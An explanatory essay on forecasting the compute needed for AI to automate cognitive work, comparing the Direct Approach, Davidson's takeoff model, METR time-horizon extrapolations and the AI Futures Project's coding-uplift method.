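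Scheibner and colleagues found that, in real text, longer context made a growing share of tokens almost perfectly predictable, while the rest became only slowly easier to predict. The two effects contributed about equally to the fall in average prediction error, or loss. A model can therefore lower its loss a good deal by becoming certain about tokens it mostly got right already. Barnett listed this among the weaknesses of his own method. He called the interpretation of loss "somewhat dubious" and thought forecasters might need to use benchmark results, meaning scores on set tasks, instead of loss.

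### Ability gained after pretraining

Developers now also raise ability in ways that the loss does not measure. Pretraining, the stage the scaling law describes, teaches a model to predict human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for answers that pass a check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Reasoning models trained this way write out long intermediate working before they answer. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it reported that scores rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. Using more compute for each answer lets the model work for longer but doesn't change the model itself, so its loss on human text stays the same.

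The Direct Approach allows for this in principle, because it estimates an upper bound on the compute needed, and reinforcement learning is another way to reach the same ability. But the bound becomes less informative as other methods improve, and Epoch AI corrected for the bound's looseness in 2023, before reasoning models existed.

A related problem affects the supply side of the forecast if forecasters measure algorithmic progress by the loss, because an improvement that doubles the number of problems solved without changing the loss then adds nothing to effective compute. They can count such an improvement only by measuring progress on tasks, and then they need another way to estimate how much of that progress human-level AI requires.

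Training for usefulness can also make a model easier to recognise. In Jones and Bergen's test, judges took GPT-4o for the human 21% of the time when it had only the minimal instruction. They chose ELIZA, a far less able rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Judges in these games also took ignorance as a sign of humanity, and knowing too much was one of the more reliable clues that a player was a machine. These results are consistent with Barnett and Besiroglu's claim that a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human, and they show that the gap between the two can be large when developers stop training for imitation.

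### Web text and scientific work

The mismatch between DeepMind's web text and scientific papers matters because different kinds of writing have different entropies, and probably different scaling curves. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that academic and technical English usually has significantly lower entropy than English in general. Scheibner and colleagues found that poetry was harder to predict than web text or Wikipedia, and that its prediction error, unlike theirs, seemed to level off. They couldn't tell whether such differences came from the writing itself or from the models' training data. Barnett said he would not put too much trust in the DeepMind law and that the method needed scaling data from better text.

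Sempere questioned the assumption that language is ergodic, meaning that one long sample represents the whole. He was unsure whether it holds for texts that contain new discoveries, and whether the whole means everything people have written or everything they ever might write. The concern has some merit, because a model that matches the distribution of existing papers will mostly write papers like the existing ones, and transformative papers are by definition unusual. When a reader raised the same concern, Barnett replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches, and that language models already write poems that appear nowhere in their training data.

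Barnett also defended treating research as writing papers. Real research involves hypotheses, experiments and data, but he argued that a process that reliably produces good papers without fraud must be carrying out those steps somewhere. The argument depends on the condition about fraud, because a judge who sees only the text cannot tell a measured result from a plausible invented one. A model could therefore pass the judge's test at full paper length without being able to run an experiment. Giving the judge a laboratory would fix this, but no scaling law for text describes how much compute a model would need to pass that test.

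### What the method still bounds

Sempere liked the approach and recommended publication. He described its output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and thought the report should have said so more plainly. Besides the conditions on text length and the scaling law, the bound requires E to be the entropy of the text in question. If the entropy is below E, the estimate isn't an upper bound.

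Barnett took 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a reasonable hard upper limit on the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2022 algorithms, and put his central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵. He warned that the true requirement might be so far below the bound that the method would be "fairly useless". The calculation gives only an upper bound, so a large result is not evidence that human-level AI is far away.

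## Estimating the requirement for partial and full automation

In Cotra's report and the Direct Approach, AI contributes nothing to its own development until a training run meets a single compute requirement. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) instead sets a separate requirement for each share of human work that AI could do. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10³² FLOP to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that can do all of them. He calls this 10,000-fold difference the effective FLOP gap and the time it takes to cross it "takeoff". The median takeoff in his simulations is about three years.

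### What 20% of cognitive tasks means

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber does many of these, such as diagnosing a problem and choosing how to fix it. Davidson weights each task by the total pay people earned for doing it in 2020, so "20% of tasks" means tasks that accounted for 20% of all pay for cognitive tasks that year.

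AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and workflows, and could make them within a year if they treated it as a priority. AI can readily automate the task if the world also has enough computing capacity to run enough copies to replace everyone doing it. Both definitions describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half goes to workers, so AI that could readily automate 20% of their tasks could add about $10 trillion a year.

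Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through one or two isolated successes, such as driving, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy.

### Where the two requirements come from

Davidson bases his compute requirement for full automation on Cotra's estimates for TAI, so any doubt about the biological anchors applies to it too. He takes her median as 10³⁵ FLOP and adds one order of magnitude, because doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy. In his simulations he shifts her whole distribution up in the same way, and he lowers the probability that even evolution's compute would not be enough, from 10% to 4%.

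The size of the gap is his own estimate. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests (OOM) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement for full automation | sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Differences in difficulty between domains | about 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Practical difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |
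| Improvement with scale within one domain | about 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | constrains the starting point | 3 |
| Animal brain size | about 3 | 2 |
| Length of training horizon | more than 5 | 2 |

The largest training run when Davidson was writing used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so if full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap cannot exceed 11.5 OOM. (His summary gives 7.5, which looks like an arithmetic error.) He also judged that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would not be enough to automate 20% of tasks, which lowers the upper limit to 9 OOM.

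To estimate the spread between domains, Davidson used another forecaster's extrapolation of language models' benchmark scores, in which the easiest benchmark reaches 90% with about 4 OOM less training compute than the hardest. He subtracted one OOM because models trained according to newer scaling laws use compute more efficiently, then added two because paid work is more varied than benchmarks. Ignoring their signs, these adjustments total 3 OOM, nearly as much as the measured spread. He found a similar spread between kinds of training. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, had about as many parameters as GPT-1 but took roughly 4 OOM more compute to train.

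Comparisons of brain size suggest a much smaller gap. Davidson reads the research as showing that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Under the Chinchilla law, a model ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute to train, which makes the gap 2 OOM. Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic. A similar calculation using chimpanzees, whose brains have about a third as many synapses as people's, gives 1 to 2 OOM.

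Both brain arguments rely on a single scale of ability, on which AI passes the least capable worker first and the most capable last. But a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. AI may use such advantages to do a fifth of all tasks long before it can do the rest, so the brain comparisons probably understate the gap between the requirements for partial and full automation, as Davidson acknowledges.

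He still settles on 4 OOM rather than 5 or more, partly because automating part of a job is difficult. Suppose that every job consists of 90 small tasks drawn from the same 100, and that AI is no use to an employer until it can do 80 of the job's 90 tasks. If AI learns the tasks in random order, it becomes useful for nearly every job at about the same late stage, and can do those jobs entirely soon afterwards.

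Davidson's best guess for the gap between the requirements for partial and full automation is 4 orders of magnitude (OOM), with a range of 1 to 8. His best guess would be 2 to 3 OOM if full automation took only 10³⁰ FLOP, and 5 to 6 OOM if it took 10³⁸ or more.

### The requirements in between

Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, also needs a requirement for every other share of tasks. The code places each one a fixed fraction or multiple of the gap below the full requirement, measured in OOM, and draws straight lines between them on a logarithmic scale. The 50% requirement lies four sevenths of the gap below the top, and the requirement for the very first task lies one and a half times the gap below it. The best-guess inputs give this schedule:

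| Share of cognitive tasks | Requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|
| The first task | 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

Epoch AI wrote the code. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can enter their own values.

### How the model runs

At each step in time, the simulation goes through the same loop:

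1. Multiply the quality of software by FLOP per dollar and by spending on the largest training run, which gives the effective compute of that run.
2. Look up the share of tasks that AI can now do, and check that there is enough computing capacity to run the copies.
3. Add AI labour to the production of goods and services, to hardware research and to software research.
4. Work out how much the research improves hardware and software.
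5. Set the next step's spending, which grows with world output, and start again.

Step 3 uses a production function for each of the three activities. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each one combines capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity factor. Economists call this type a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution, and a stripped-down version without capital shows how it treats bottlenecks:

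$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 y_i^{\,\rho}\, di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here y_i is the amount of task i done, and ρ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When ρ is negative, a shortage of any one task limits total output, just as a shortage of doors limits how many houses can be finished, however many bricks there are.

Suppose that AI takes over a share x of the tasks. The workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour. If AI does just enough of its own tasks to keep pace, total output rises by the same factor. If AI does an unlimited amount of them, the automated tasks drop out of the formula, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The output of the human tasks then sets the total, and the gain is

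$$\frac{1}{(1-x)^{\,1-1/\rho}}$$

Davidson guesses that ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. The same factors apply to research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about his findings, he expects AI research to run 1.3 times as fast if AI does 20% of its tasks, and 1.8 times as fast if AI does 40%. Both figures are near the bottom of the formula's range.

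The full model reserves a fixed share of tasks for machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson estimates, in what he calls a wild guess, that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the limit is the computing power available for experiments instead of equipment.

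Step 4 relates progress to all the research done so far:

$$\text{quality} \propto (\text{cumulative research input})^{\,r}$$

Each doubling of cumulative input produces r doublings of quality. For hardware, r is 5.2, the ratio of annual growth in FLOP per dollar on graphics chips (28%) to annual growth in cumulative research spending (5.4%) between 2006 and 2022. The model lowers r as chips approach physical limits. For software, r is 1.25, based on much weaker data. The best measure Davidson found was the compute needed to reach a given accuracy at recognising images, which had halved every 16 months. He assumed that the algorithms relevant to full automation improve more slowly, doubling in efficiency every two and a half years. Assuming faster improvement would bring his dates forward by two to five years.

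Researchers also duplicate each other's work, so the model raises each year's input to a power below 1 before adding it to the total. At the default power of 0.7, doubling the input in a given year yields only about 1.6 times the progress.

In Davidson's model, spending follows recent trends until AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, when governments and investors "wake up" to AI's value. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips then roughly triples every year until it reaches a limit of about 10%, and worldwide spending on chips doubles every three years. Hardware research grows by 17% a year and software research by 25%. Davidson based these rates on precedents such as munitions production in the Second World War and American defence research after it. The model does not derive investment from expected profits, and he describes the investment assumptions as "hacky". *GATE*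 (2025), which also ties AI progress to economic growth, adds costs for expanding computing capacity quickly.

### How long the crossing takes

Davidson first estimated by hand how long the crossing would take without AI speeding it up. Giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips quickly covers about one of the gap's four orders of magnitude. The other three depend on chip production, better hardware and better software, which together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the crossing takes about eight years. In the full simulation, extra delays stretch this to about 12 years. If AI contributes to research and output, the crossing takes about five years.

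A rough calculation shows why help from AI makes crossing the gap about two and a half times faster. Suppose that the automated share, x, rises evenly from 20% to 100% as effective compute crosses the gap, and that progress speeds up only by the lower factor, 1/(1 − x). Each part of the crossing then takes 1 − x times as long as it would without AI's help. The average of 1 − x over this range is 0.4, so the whole crossing takes 40% as long. The close match with the simulation is partly a coincidence, because the simulation also includes bottlenecks and rising spending.

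Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and repeated them with a lower median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP.

| Simulations | Result | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median requirement 10³⁶ | Year AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Median requirement 10³⁶ | Years from 20% to 100% | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
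| Median requirement 10³¹ | Year AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2033 | 2054 |
| Median requirement 10³¹ | Years from 20% to 100% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |

The durations count only the simulations in which full automation arrives by 2100. The median of 2.9 years is shorter than the five years in the best-guess run for two reasons. He discards any draw that implies AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 OOM. Many draws also make AI research easier to automate than other work, so AI is already doing much of that research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in general. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on Epoch AI's website gives slightly later and slower medians of 2045 and 3.6 years.

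None of this involves a sudden jump in ability. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, one reader compares the process to the face of Everest, which rises gradually from each millimetre to the next but is still too steep to ski down. Davidson's personal estimates have the same median of three years but a wider spread, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He extended the short end to allow for a jump in ability and the long end to allow for delays in gathering data and putting AI to use.

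He also expects AI to take less than a year to go from matching people at every cognitive task to greatly surpassing them. Human effort alone was doubling software efficiency about once a year, and he thinks there would be enough copies of the new AI to multiply that effort more than tenfold.

### Why early AI labour brings the date forward

Given nearly the same distribution of requirements, Cotra's method gives a median of 2053 and Davidson's gives 2043. For his best-guess requirement, Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to help from AI that cannot yet do everything, and about two years to faster growth in spending.

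| Requirement for full automation (FLOP) | Gap (OOM) | Date by Cotra's method | Date in the Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Cotra's date is for TAI, an easier milestone, so the table understates the difference. The first section's formula for the wait assumes a constant growth rate. In Davidson's model the rate rises over time, so the last few OOM take the least time, and an error in the requirement shifts the date less. Raising the requirement a millionfold delays Cotra's date by 19 years and Davidson's by 12.

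If everything else stays the same, a wider gap lengthens the time between partial and full automation but makes full automation arrive earlier. If the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, widening the gap from 4 to 6 OOM lowers the requirement for 20% of tasks from 10³² to 10³⁰. At 0.4 OOM a year, developers reach the lower figure about five years sooner, so AI starts helping with research that much earlier.

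When Davidson varied one input at a time, the time between partial and full automation depended most on the requirement for full automation, then on the gap between the two requirements, then on the penalty for researchers working in parallel, and then on the returns to software research. Assuming that AI can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each problem brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

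### Objections to the model's structure

The schedule ties together requirements that may be unrelated. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but keeps the requirement for 20% automation at 10³². The gap between them widens from 4 OOM to 7, and because the code spaces all the requirements in proportion to this gap, the 5% requirement falls from 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁹. Investors in the model then wake up about two and a half years earlier, solely because the forecaster raised the estimate for the hardest tasks.

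One defence is that if tasks differ widely in difficulty above the 20% mark, they probably do below it too. That is a reasonable guess, but it could plausibly fail, for example if language models can handle the first fifth of tasks and the rest need reinforcement learning that uses far more compute. Changing the code to tie the lower requirements only to the 20% figure leaves the wake-up date unchanged and lengthens this crossing from about 8.6 years to 11.

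Davidson's lesson that a slower crossing means an earlier date also depends on everything else staying the same, which it may not in practice. If companies find AI hard to fit into their work, the crossing will be slower, but the tasks left to people will probably also hold back research more. With a gap of 7 OOM, a ρ of −1.25 and no option to trade training for longer thinking, full automation arrives later than in his best guess, even though its requirement is the same. At that ρ, automating half of research speeds it up by at most 3.5 times instead of 8. His lesson is correct about the model, but it applies to the world only if whatever slows the crossing does not also delay its end, and he doesn't argue for this.

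A similar problem affects his claim that a crossing won't last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard to reach. He found it difficult to produce a longer crossing in the simulation without setting the requirement for full automation to at least 10³⁸ FLOP. But the simulation has no input for training data, and investment never collapses in it. If AI handled the easy tasks and then ran short of good data for the rest, disappointed investors might withdraw, and the crossing could take decades even with a low compute requirement. Davidson does list data among his omissions, and he thinks including it could make the crossing slower or faster.

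An economy that automates its 2020 tasks will invent new ones, which also makes the requirement hard to estimate. Davidson suggests counting the new tasks in the requirement and lowering ρ to make automated tasks matter less. But the number of new tasks depends on how long the transition from partial to full automation takes, which the simulation is supposed to work out.

### Kannegieter's reasons for later dates

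Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* accepts the basic loop but gives five separate reasons to expect it to run more slowly.

His first two objections are to the idea that enough compute would make up for any weakness in 2020 algorithms. He argued that good training data may run out or get worse as AI-written text fills the internet, and that copyright lawsuits may restrict the rest. He also argued that language models lacked common sense and abstract reasoning, and that scaling them up would not supply either. If he is right, no amount of compute would be enough without a new idea, so the requirement of 10³⁶ is meaningless. However, he was writing before the first reasoning models, so his evidence has little bearing on current systems. One commenter on the review agreed that scaling would not be enough, but expected AI assistants to help researchers find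 the missing ideas, which would allow the feedback loop to continue.

Kannegieter's third reason is that automation may raise world output by less than Davidson assumes, perhaps by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, which would leave less money for AI. In response to Davidson, he accepted that investors could make up for this by putting a larger share of output into AI.

The fourth is the penalty for researchers working in parallel. Kannegieter thinks it should be much harsher for AI, because rival companies and countries duplicate each other's work in secret. Changing the power from 0.7 to 0.1 is drastic, since at 0.1, doubling the research input in a year adds only 7% to that year's progress. The change moves the best-guess date from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who made the same change to other settings found delays of two or three years. The commenter also questioned whether the penalty should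 apply at all when AI makes each researcher twice as fast, because the number of people duplicating work stays the same. This is a good objection to the model as well as to the review, since the model treats extra AI labour as extra input of the same kind.

The last reason is a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimated that an invasion would delay AI by 20 months and cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035. Multiplying the two gives an expected delay of eight months, which is small compared with the decades between the model's early and late dates.

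### Whether anyone can measure the 20%

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson acknowledges that he knows of no straightforward way to measure the share of tasks that AI can do, and he warns that such quantities risk being "made-up concepts" taken from a growth model.

The share of tasks that AI could "readily" automate is hard to measure, because it depends on which tasks organisations could hand over after a year of determined effort, and most organisations have not made that effort. Revenue is easier to observe. In 2023 Davidson took estimates of the AI market, at $10 billion to $100 billion a year, as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. But revenue reflects what customers have already bought, which his definition deliberately leaves out. He expects well-behaved AI to take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95% in practice, compared with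 about three years for its abilities to increase by the same amount, so revenue would lag further and further behind ability during the transition.

He considered other measures. He suggests timing the rise in economic growth from 5% to 20% a year. Growth is well recorded, but it may respond only long after the abilities appear. Another option is to time how long people and AI together take to go from producing twice as much research as people would alone to producing ten times as much. This is closer to what drives the model, but someone has to estimate what the researchers would have achieved without AI. Until people agree on one of these measures, they can accept the same revenue figures and benchmark scores and still disagree about whether AI has passed the 20% mark.

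## Estimating the requirement from task length, coding speed-up and revenue

Forecasters who built models in 2025 and 2026 start from something they can measure in today's AI, such as the length of task it can complete, instead of estimating what share of all human tasks it could take over. They fit a curve relating this measure to effective compute, decide what value the milestone requires, and read the compute requirement off the curve. That value is still a guess, and most of their disagreements are about it and the shape of the curve.

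If the measure Y rises as a fixed power ε of effective compute, the requirement is

$$R = E_{\text{now}} \left(\frac{Y_{\text{milestone}}}{Y_{\text{now}}}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

where E_now is the effective compute of today's best model. For METR's 50% time horizon, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put ε at about 0.45. Doubling the task length then takes about 4.6 times the effective compute. In the Direct Approach, doubling the length of text that passes as human took 50 to 90 times as much.

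METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. Reaching a horizon of one working month, about 170 hours, would take over 300 times that model's effective compute, or 2.5 OOM. The 12-hour starting point is uncertain, though. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Reaching a working month would take 2,000 times the model's effective compute from the low end of that interval and 8 times from the high end.

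### Why the horizon might grow in step with compute

Whitfill and his co-authors wanted to know what happens to the time horizon if developers stop increasing compute so fast. They assume that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, AC, where C is training compute and A the gain from better algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve at a rate set by experimental compute E, the compute a developer uses to try out ideas:

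$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes the returns to running more experiments. Researchers do not appear in the second equation, so compute is always the scarce input. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips.

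If A grows at a steady rate, the second equation requires A to the power −β times E to the power λ to stay constant, so algorithms must grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. At recent rates of compute growth, progress settles into this pattern within months. The horizon's growth rate is ε times the combined growth of training compute and algorithms. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, it follows that

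$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

The horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. If both rates are constant, ε is also constant, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. An earlier estimate for OpenAI put λ/β at 0.95. With ε at 0.45, a tenfold increase in research compute then multiplies the horizon by nearly eight.

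Two steady trends over the same years do not show that one causes the other, so the paper uses a separate test. If ε is constant, models that share algorithms but differ in training compute should lie on a straight line on a log-log plot of horizon against compute. The test used several sizes of two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with horizons mostly inferred from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families over about four OOM of compute, but the line flattened at the top.

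One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so its largest models used their compute inefficiently. With a correction for this based on the Chinchilla law, the single slope explained 95%. The paper does not treat the test as decisive, since it covers only two model families and the line still bends slightly.

Their equations also imply that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, close to an earlier estimate from language models' prediction error. The 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so the agreement is weak evidence. Leaving researchers out of the equations seems to matter less. Using a rough estimate of the returns to research staff, they calculate that halving the growth of compute while hiring continued would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

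### The delay from slower spending

To turn this into a forecast, Whitfill and his co-authors reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years they used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

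| Milestone | Delay compared with extending the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

The delay grows with difficulty because AI reaches the easier milestones before the slowdown. If the horizon takes 14 months to double after 2028 instead of 7, each remaining doubling adds seven months to the delay. An AI model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the doublings needed to reach a one-month horizon at 80% fall in the slow years.

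If the slight bend in the line is real, the delays are longer. A version of the model in which ε falls as compute rises delays one-week tasks at 50% reliability by 7 years instead of 2. But the horizon's growth might also be speeding up. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with the seven months that Whitfill and colleagues took from METR's data for 2019 to 2025. If compute growth did not speed up as well, ε has been rising, in which case Whitfill and colleagues would treat their delays as upper bounds. Either way, their dates assume that AI never does enough research to make up for the missing compute.

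### How the AI Futures Model sets its requirement

AI's contribution to research is central to the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025. The group became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The model starts from METR's trend. The forecaster picks the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model converts it into an effective compute requirement.

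The model then calculates when effective compute will reach that level. More capable AI does more of the coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster. AI also gains research taste, the group's term for skill in choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding and better taste improve the software, which raises the effective compute of the next AI. As in Davidson's model, ideas get harder to find and compute for experiments runs short. So as coding gets faster, speeding it up further helps less, but better taste still makes every experiment more useful.

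After the Automated Coder, the model forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches the best human's and which makes human researchers obsolete. In the fastest simulations, improvements in taste then make each doubling of ability quicker than the last, even without extra compute or better coding. In the slowest, progress stalls until the company gets more compute.

With median inputs, the group's earlier model for *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027 or 2028. The new one predicted 2032. The AI Futures Project puts the shift at three to five years and attributes most of it to how it models research automation, because it now expects AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automatic. New evidence about AI systems played a smaller part. A change of this kind can move a forecast by years. If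 people working alone would need six more years, AI that doubles the average pace of research cuts the wait to three years, while AI that speeds it up by a fifth cuts it to five.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, got a median of late 2030 using his own inputs. He moved his personal forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had similarly adjusted the earlier model's December 2028 date to 2030 for his own forecast, and by the end of 2025 he thought his date looked better.

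### Whether each doubling gets easier

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, disagreed widely about the horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo's median was three years of work in December, and he cut it to one year in April after seeing Opus 4.6. Lifland's median was 125 years, which is longer than anyone's career and so makes sense only for a project that many people work on together.

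Kokotajlo thinks AI only needs to handle tasks long enough for its progress to outpace the length of its remaining tasks. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland wrote that he did not fully understand this argument. He guessed that, apart from the model's inputs, he and Kokotajlo differed most in intuition, because Kokotajlo felt that recent progress in coding was leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028.

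The gap between 1 year and 125 years is about seven doublings, which take a little over two years at four months each. That is a moderate difference for this subject. The forecast depends much more on whether each doubling takes the same amount of effective compute as the one before. The table below assumes an illustrative 80% horizon of two hours, a first doubling that takes four months, and effective compute that grows at a constant rate.

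| Each doubling takes | Time to reach one working year (10 doublings) | Time to reach 125 working years (17 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less compute than the last | 2.2 years | 2.8 years |
| the same compute as the last | 3.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 10% more compute than the last | 5.3 years | 13.5 years |

In the first row the horizon grows superexponentially and becomes infinite after three years and four months, so Lifland and Kokotajlo's disagreement about the required length makes a difference of only seven months, compared with eight years in the last row. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that changing this one input in the AI Futures Model could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that nobody has defined time horizons well enough to settle the input's value.

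The group favours superexponential growth because it expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length, which corresponds to an infinite horizon. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than the work a person can do in a career. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, so AI that reliably handled ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. The horizon could keep growing exponentially to 100 or 1,000 years without becoming infinite.

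Kokotajlo replied with a toy model. Suppose that a person's performance on a task starts at h₀ and improves by h per hour, while the AI's starts at a₀ and improves by a per hour. The AI starts ahead but improves more slowly, and its time horizon is the moment when the person catches up:

$$t = \frac{a_0 - h_0}{h - a}$$

If the AI starts 10 points ahead and gains 4 points an hour while the person gains 5, the person catches up after 10 hours, which is the AI's horizon. The horizon is 20 hours if the AI gains 4.5 points an hour and 40 hours if it gains 4.75. If it gains 5, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite. Equal increases in the AI's rate therefore lengthen the horizon by growing amounts.

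The physicist answered that performance does not rise in a straight line, because extra time and compute bring diminishing returns and eventually none. Kokotajlo accepted this but said that curved lines lead to the same conclusion. He also thought it reasonable to keep an exponential trend and choose a lower horizon for the Automated Coder, which the model allows. The toy model shows how a finite improvement in AI could produce an infinite horizon, but it gives little information about when that would happen. The sharp bend could come long after AI can replace software engineers, so a forecaster could accept the whole argument and still use the middle row of the table.

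### Coding speed-up

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project considered both problems "huge weaknesses" of the method, and doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to set the requirement. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

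In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the part that AI contributes. With u for today's uplift, u* for the uplift at the milestone and d for the doubling time, the wait is

$$d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^* - 1}{u - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

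None of the three inputs is well measured. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present coding speed-up is a factor of 1.04, the bottom of the 1.04 to 1.2 range that METR found in a study. METR thought its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in an April 2026 survey, but Kokotajlo expects them to overestimate. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research work, and AI probably speeds up coding more than the rest of that work.

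The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. But the first survey's figure was a median among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second's was a geometric mean, so the change of method may explain some of the rise. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

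The table shows how the date changes when one of his inputs changes and the others stay the same.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Uplift at the Automated Coder is 32 | 4.95 | September 2028 |

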